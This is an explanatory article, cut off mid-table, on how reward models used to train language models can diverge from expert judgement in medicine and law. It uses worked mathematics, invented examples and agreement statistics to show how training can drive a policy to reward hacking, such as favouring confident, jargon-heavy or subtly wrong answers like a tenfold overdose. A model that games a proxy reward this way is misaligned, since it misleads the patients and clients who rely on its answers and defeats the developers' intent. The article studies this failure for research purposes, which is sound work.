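# When reward models diverge from expert judgement in medicine, law and other specialised fields

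## How a reward model stands in for an expert

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number that rates the answer's quality. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because training requires far more judgements than people could make by hand. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" and the score it is trained to increase the "proxy reward". The score is a proxy because it only estimates what the developers want, such as medical answers that a careful doctor would approve.

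The reward model's estimate can fail badly in fields where one technical word decides whether an answer is safe. The score may then rise during training while doctors or lawyers would judge the answers to be getting worse. To check for this, researchers compare the score with a reference judgement, a more trusted verdict from experts or from a panel of stronger models. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and law. There is far less from engineering, accountancy and other specialised fields, and findings from medicine and law may not apply to them.

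### Learning a score from comparisons

One common way to build a reward model starts with people comparing answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors took part, ranking four to nine answers to each question, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. OpenAI had screened the contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which is a qualification in medicine or law.

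The reward model itself begins as a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put a scalar head in its place: a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. That number means nothing at first. It acquires a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If two answers to one question have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula puts the probability that a judge prefers the first at

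$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

and the training loss for each recorded comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss over all the comparisons.

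The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. Developers also usually record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, so a rejected answer that contains a fatal dose counts no more than one that is merely clumsy. Meta trained its Llama 2 models with a version of the loss that included a margin for strong preferences, but Lambert notes that the company dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

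### A model as the judge

Developers can also skip the comparisons and have an existing language model judge the answers. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the length and order of the answers, and then to name the better answer or declare a tie. With other prompts, the model gives a grade from 1 to 10, which developers rescale and use directly as the reward.

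Preferences from AI models are attractive because they are cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per question, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. In specialised fields, the bias is more worrying. A tired doctor's mistakes tend to differ from case to case and partly average out over many cases, but a model that confuses two similar drug names may do so every time, and collecting more of its verdicts will not help.

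### Rubrics and verifiers

The newest of these methods breaks the judgement into parts. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each of them. Rubrics had already served to test finished models. HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the same device into a training signal. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, with $k$ criteria of weight $w_j$, they set the reward at

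$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the verifier finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if it does not. Each criterion belongs to one of four categories with a fixed weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). The pitfalls are common errors, phrased positively in training, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding them.

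One rubric from their medical data is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction has its own risks. Suppose a terse answer applies the formula, recommends 150 mEq and stops, while a thorough one explains everything well but recommends 1,500 mEq because of an extra zero.

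| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | not met | met |
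| Mentions the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38** | **4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81** |

The answer with the tenfold overdose scores more than twice as high as the safe one, even though the verifier has made no mistake. An example of rubric-writing instructions that Lambert reprints defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but the weighted sum here deducts only a fifth of the marks for missing one.

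Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to a judge model that returned a single grade. This did somewhat better in their tests, but a single grade doesn't show how much each criterion counted. Other designs give bad features negative weights, which can push the simple formula's score above 1. With weights of 5 and −4, for example, the denominator is 1 and a perfect answer scores 5. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead divide by the sum of the absolute weights and give credit for each bad feature an answer avoids, so the perfect answer scores 9/9. HealthBench allows between −10 and +10 points per criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single HealthBench conversation can therefore score below zero, and only the average over all conversations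 stays between 0 and 1.

Grading a mathematics problem with a known answer amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics are mainly useful for questions with no known answer, as in much of medicine and law. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers now use rubrics for these questions and also to supplement checkable answers where they exist.

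### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. Most developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and so maximise

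$$\mathbb{E}\,(r(x,y)) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there to keep the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

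*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Using the group's average removes the need for a second large model to estimate the expected reward. If every answer in the group contains the same error, the comparison does nothing to make that error less likely.

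Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. The policy's own probabilities then act as an implicit reward, so mistakes in the pairs affect the policy directly.

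Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) combined most of these pieces in *LexReward*, a project on Chinese law. They worked with legal experts to list what makes a legal answer good, under the headings of style, legal elements and chain of reasoning. They wrote rubrics for each heading and scored answers with fixed rules or a judge model. They turned the scores into preference pairs, which they used for DPO and to train Bradley-Terry reward models, and then used those reward models in GRPO. The experts' judgement therefore reaches the final policy through a list, a rubric, an automatic scorer, a set of pairs and a reward model, and some of it can be lost at each step.

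### Three gaps between the score and the expert

Some of the loss occurs before any model is trained, because experts do not record everything people want. A doctor who marks answer A as better than answer B does not record why. A rubric leaves out whatever its writer did not think of. For example, the bicarbonate rubric has no criterion about potassium, which bicarbonate can lower, so an answer that omits it loses no points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges a version of this problem, since the contractors had to guess what users meant. The "expert" record may also come from a model. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics from reference answers, which they treated as a substitute for expert supervision.

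Even on ordinary answers, the score can also differ from the experts' recorded judgements. A reward model has seen a limited number of comparisons and may have learned to reward whatever happened to go with approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives authoritative tone and formatting as typical examples. With rubrics, the corresponding fault is a verifier that marks a criterion as met when it isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this from flaws in the rubric itself. They test for verifier failure by giving the same answers and rubric to a panel of three stronger models, and for rubric flaws by asking strong judges to compare answers without the rubric.

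The remaining gap concerns the unusual answers that training produces. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, but the policy shifts towards answers that score highly, whether they deserve it or the reward model overrates them. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one in a thousand of the starting model's answers. This will barely affect its result on a test of ordinary answers. But training makes the overrated answers more likely, and they may end up as half of what the policy writes, while the reward model's result on the original test does not change.

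Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but later the policy reaches regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that reduce, the quality it was meant to measure. Overoptimisation means training past the point where further gains in the proxy reward lower true quality. Where that point lies depends on how the score's errors are distributed.

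*DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy, and describes retraining it on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. In medicine or law, each round of retraining needs new judgements from experts, or a model's estimates of them.

### Why technical language widens the gaps

In everyday prose, a slightly different word usually matters little, such as "lovely" instead of "pleasant" in a travel tip. In the invented pairs below, however, changing a few words reverses or removes the point.

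| What changes | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Negated finding | "No evidence of pulmonary embolism." | "Evidence of pulmonary embolism." |
| Side of the body | "Fracture of the left femoral neck." | "Fracture of the right femoral neck." |
| Dose unit | "Levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily." | "Levothyroxine 50 milligrams daily." |
| Burden of proof | "The claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent." | "The defendant must prove that he was not negligent." |
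| Qualification | "Metformin is suitable, provided her kidney function is adequate." | "Metformin is suitable." |

A correct and an incorrect version of a professional text can differ only in a dose unit or the side of a fracture, while both have the grammar and tone of the profession. To separate them, a reward model must give very different scores to nearly identical texts, and ordinary comparison data contains few such pairs. Two answers sampled from a language model usually differ in many ways at once, so the one with the right dose unit also differs in length, layout and tone, and the reward model can learn to reward any of these instead. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. A reward model that receives only the radiology report, without the X-ray, cannot determine whether the fracture is on the left.

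Rubrics help only if the verifier applies them closely. The recurrent failures that Mahmoud and colleagues list include accepting a related concept as the required one, checking the broad topic rather than the precise claim, and passing an answer that makes the main claim but omits a required qualifier. A verifier could easily make the last mistake with the metformin pair. Style scores can ignore content altogether. The style reward of Cai and colleagues compares features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length with those of real Chinese judicial documents and doesn't take the question into account, so an answer that swaps claimant and defendant would score nearly as well. Their other two rewards do assess content.

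The KL penalty does little to prevent errors this small, because it measures changes in probability, not in meaning. If the starting model would write "left" half the time and "right" half the time, a policy that always writes "left" adds only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the KL divergence. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the resulting penalty is less than 0.03. A slight gain in score outweighs it, whether or not "left" is correct.

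Few people could catch such errors. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has 20,166 questions and about 155,000 criteria, and a doctor who spent one minute on each criterion would need roughly 2,600 hours. The researchers used models to write the criteria because human-written rubrics were scarce. They suspect that the criteria describing pitfalls were the weakest, because anticipating which mistakes matter often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

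Lay readers are easier to hire, but they cannot check a dose or a statute, so they tend to judge what they can see, and fluent jargon looks to them like competence. According to Lambert, a standard example of overoptimisation is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Cai and colleagues list "fluent but legally unreliable explanations" among the failures of legal models. When lay raters prefer such an explanation to a plainer, correct one, it enters the data as the chosen answer, and the reward model learns to score jargon higher.

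## What the mathematics predicts

Simple cases of reward hacking are easy to work out on paper. With the usual penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model, a short calculation gives the exact mix of answers that is optimal under the training objective. The calculation works for any reward model, so it also shows how true quality changes as training optimises a faulty score more strongly.

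### The policy that training aims for

For a single question, training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while adding up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$, a standard device for handling such a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to one answer's probability to zero gives

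$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \eta = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\eta$ are the same for every answer, they contribute only a common factor, and the solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. The odds between two answers change by a factor of $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, which for a given $\beta$ depends only on the difference between their scores. Halving $\beta$ squares that factor.

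Real training only approximates this optimum, and some developers no longer use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, and how close the trained policy gets to this depends on when training stops. The same paper points out that the penalty limits how far a bad score can move the policy but does not correct the score.

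### How a rare wrong answer takes over

Suppose the starting model can give three answers to a medical question. One is adequate, one is good, and one sounds authoritative but is wrong. The reward model scores the first two correctly but badly overrates the third.

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.699 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.300 | 2 | 2 |
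| Authoritative but wrong | 0.001 | −2 | 4 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^4 = 54.6$ and $e^8 = 2{,}981$. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 5.16, 16.38 and 2.98, which add up to 24.53. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.211, 0.668 and 0.122. The expected true value is therefore 0.211 × 1 + 0.668 × 2 − 0.122 × 2, or about 1.30. The same steps with other values of $\beta$ give the rest of this table.

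| | Adequate | Good | Wrong | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.456 | 0.531 | 0.013 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.211 | 0.668 | 0.122 | 2.03 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 3.81 | −1.62 | 6.03 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. True value peaks at about 1.52, near $\beta = 0.76$, when the wrong answer still makes up less than 3% of the output. By $\beta = 0.5$ the gain in true value is gone, and by $\beta = 0.25$ the policy gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

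Yet this reward model would look excellent on the starting model's answers. Its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with true value, and it correctly ranks 99.5% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real training runs. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then increased the proxy reward using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

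With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked after more optimisation. In these runs the KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy stop sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

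"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that its experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. In medicine the second gap could be larger. If the gold judge, like the proxy, gave high scores to wrong answers that sound authoritative, its score would keep rising while a doctor's rating fell.

Later work has found the same general rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference judgement. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

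Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a rule. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

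$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

This is discouraging for fields where experts do the labelling. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data's ceiling by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues advise setting $K$ roughly in line with $\ln(pM)$. For 1,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that is only about 2.3, well below the 6.03 in the last row of the worked example. They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. But their judge was again a model, this time with 70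 billion parameters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Exponential tilting gives most weight to the answers with the highest scores, so errors there should do most of the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. They assume that the true values of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a value is simply a rank. They also assume that the proxy shuffles these values without changing their overall distribution, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$ and not on the proxy's errors. The expected true value is then a weighted average,

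$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv},$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true value of the answer to which the proxy gives the score $u$. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the score, so an error at the top of the proxy's range counts far more than the same error at the bottom.

The formula gives these results for four different proxies. The starting model's average is 0.50.

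| Proxy | True value at $\beta = 0.1$ (KL 1.30) | True value at $\beta = 0.01$ (KL 3.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom half | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gives the worst 1% the highest scores | 0.81 | 0.37 |

If a reward model reverses the order of the entire bottom half of answers, training barely suffers. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones does slight harm. But promoting a few terrible answers to the top eventually leaves the policy worse than it was before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly, and they base a method of refining rubrics on that idea. For medicine and law, the table suggests that the reward model must also keep bad answers out of the top.

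The assumptions leave out how much harm a bad answer can do and how style can affect the score, both of which matter in these fields. True value is only a rank, so an answer recommending a lethal dose counts as no worse than any other answer ranked last. The proxy score depends only on true value, so two equally good answers must get the same score, even if one is full of jargon.

### True quality and spurious appeal

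Gans's model does allow for jargon. It splits the reward into two parts,

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)\, s,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the answer is acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on real quality. In a legal answer, $s$ might be an assured tone. Putting this into the tilting formula multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$ for its quality and by $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$ for its tone. Between two equally correct answers, training therefore favours the more assured one, and does so more strongly as $\beta$ falls.

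Whether this lowers quality depends on which answers have the spurious feature. If an assured tone is equally common among good and bad answers, its effect on the average cancels out, and true quality still rises, though more slowly than it would with a perfect score. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could slow the gold reward's rise but never reverse it, so the fall they observed must have another cause. They attribute it mostly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained.

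Quality can fall when the spurious feature is correlated with bad answers. This is plausible in professional writing, where the same edit can both introduce the feature and make the answer worse. For example, deleting "provided her kidney function is adequate" from advice about metformin makes the advice more confident and less safe.

In an example from Gans, two ordinary answers each have a probability of 0.49 and are acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. A third has a probability of 0.02 and is acceptable 40% of the time, but a high spurious score raises its total reward to 0.64, just above the best answer's 0.62. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only this third answer, and acceptability drops from 74% to 40%. Because the bad answer leads by only 0.02, it wins only under very strong optimisation. As $\beta$ falls, acceptability improves at first and drops below its starting level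 only when $\beta$ is under about 0.008. In the worked example above, the wrong answer leads by 2 points, and $\beta = 0.5$ is enough to cancel the gain.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The scores discussed so far have a maximum. Theory predicts a different failure if a few answers can get enormous scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

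A policy can raise its average reward by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model scores far too highly. To raise the average by about 10 points, it can give an answer with score $t$ a fraction $10/t$ of the time. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the starting model's chance of such a score is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed.

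| Score $t$ | How often the policy uses it | KL with heavy tail | KL with exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears. The policy can gain its 10 points, or 10,000, while nearly all its answers stay the same as before training. "Catastrophic" is a little misleading here, since the theorem describes a policy whose true quality is no better than the starting model's, not one that is much worse. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors are probably not independent.

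They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. A search for overrated text found only small gains, from strings that the language model would almost never write. These were general-purpose reward models, and the tests did not cover medical or legal errors.

A bounded reward rules out this failure. For example, the basic rubric reward of Gunjal and colleagues always lies between 0 and 1, so no answer can receive an extremely high reward. But a bound does not prevent the takeover in the worked example, where the highest score is only 4.

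### Why best-of-n behaves differently

Best-of-$n$ selection cannot exploit a heavy tail in the same way, because it can only choose from the $n$ samples. It can therefore multiply an answer's starting probability by at most $n$. KL-regularised training has no such cap, because its penalty depends on the average log-probability ratio and can stay small even when the ratio for a rare answer is very large.

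*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how fast the proxy reward can grow under best-of-n sampling. If the probability of a score above $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$, the proxy reward grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. It therefore stays bounded for a fixed $n$, even when the tail is heavy ($\theta < 1$). The paper gives a similar guarantee for training by replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more severely.

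These guarantees limit the proxy reward but do not ensure that the selected answers are good. The earlier example, with best-of-n in place of training, shows this.

| $n$ | Chance of selecting the wrong answer | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.75 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.93 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.53 |

Best-of-16 does much better than the 1.52 that the best value of $\beta$ could reach. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 4 gives the wrong answer no more advantage than a score of 2.1 would. With enough samples, however, the wrong answer will be among them, and it is then always selected.

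*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem that guarantees a turning point of this kind in its setting. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where it lies for questions with known answers. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

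$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The crossover does not require a heavy tail. Wrong medical answers could well vary more in score than correct ones, since some are obviously confused and others read like a textbook. But the estimated crossover is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With means one point apart, it comes at about 7 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at nearly 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

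### Rare faults in specialised fields

It would be natural to hope that a competent starting model is safe because it seldom produces expert-sounding errors. The tilting formula offers little comfort. A wrong answer with starting probability $p_w$ overtakes a good one with probability $p_g$ when

$$\beta < \frac{r_w - r_g}{\ln(p_g / p_w)}.$$

In the worked example, this happens at $\beta = 0.35$. If the wrong answer were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, this would still happen at $\beta = 0.16$. Halving the wrong answer's lead in score, from 2 points to 1, would lower the threshold almost as much, to 0.18. A developer may therefore gain more by slightly reducing the reward model's error about a fault than by making the fault much rarer.

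A rare fault is also easy to miss in testing. If one answer in a thousand has the fault, a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

Real training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, a protection that the formula ignores. With 64 samples per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a fault that occurs in one answer in a thousand would appear for about 6% of questions. But in a single pass through a training set as large as the 20,166 medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues, that is about 1,250 questions. If the fault is a general habit, such as leaving out qualifications, the policy could learn it from those questions and apply it to the rest.

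These predictions depend on how often the starting model makes such errors, how far the reward model overrates them, and whether the overrated answers tend to be the harmful ones, none of which can be derived from theory. The wrong answer's score of 4 was made up, and with a score of 0 the same formula predicts that true value rises steadily as $\beta$ falls.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are pessimistic about this uncertainty. Drawing on earlier proofs for particular families of distributions, they argue that the outcome depends mainly on whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than true quality does. They say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down true quality as a formula, and they regard harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default. The proofs do not establish this default, which rests on a judgement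 about how errors are distributed. In medicine and law, experts can at least grade answers during training and look for the point where their grades start to fall, provided that they agree with one another well enough to detect a fall.

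## Agreement studies: experts with one another, and models with experts

Researchers can measure how well experts agree by having several of them judge the same answers. Developers build rewards from expert judgements and also check finished rewards against them, so disagreement among experts is a problem at both stages. The evidence here comes from health care, much of it from mental health, where few objective tests can settle a dispute.

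### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 84 | 6 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers. But each of them calls 90% of the answers safe, so two people handing out verdicts at random at that rate would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

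$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The low value here points to a real weakness in the doctors' agreement, since doctor B calls only four of doctor A's ten unsafe answers unsafe.

Other versions of kappa define chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that random raters would use each category equally often, which makes $P_e$ 0.5 in this example and raises kappa to 0.76. So kappas from two studies are hard to compare unless both used the same version and had a similar share of bad answers. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, but works with any number of raters.

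For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. Suppose doctor A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and doctor B scores them 1, 2 and 3. The doctors rank the answers identically, but B is two points stricter. A common version, ICC(2,1), counts this difference in strictness as disagreement and comes to 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha, with the scores treated as evenly spaced, is 0. ICC(3,1), which ignores the difference, is 1. Uniform strictness doesn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because a stricter doctor still picks the same winner. It does matter when developers train on the grades themselves and different doctors grade different answers.

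Averaging helps. If a single rater's ICC is $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, three raters reach 0.50 and nine reach 0.75.

Disagreement among experts also limits what a model's agreement with one of them can show. Suppose each answer has two possible verdicts, one of them correct, and each doctor reaches the correct one 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two doctors will then agree about 75% of the time, and even a flawless model would agree with either doctor only 85% of the time. A model that agrees with one doctor 65% of the time, ten points less than a second doctor would, is right on only 71% of answers, so it makes almost twice as many errors as a doctor. If the model and the doctor make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates the model's accuracy.

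It is easier to agree with the average of several experts than with one expert, because averaging cancels some of each expert's error. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had two clinically trained raters score 60 chatbot replies to people in distress. The raters had a kappa of 0.40 with each other on whether a reply endorsed the user's view of events, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models outperformed the humans.

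### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines expert disagreement in mental health. The researchers wrote prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how directly the imagined user described the problem, and collected 360 answers from four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists used a detailed rubric to score every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

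| Factor | ICC(2,1), one rater | Average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
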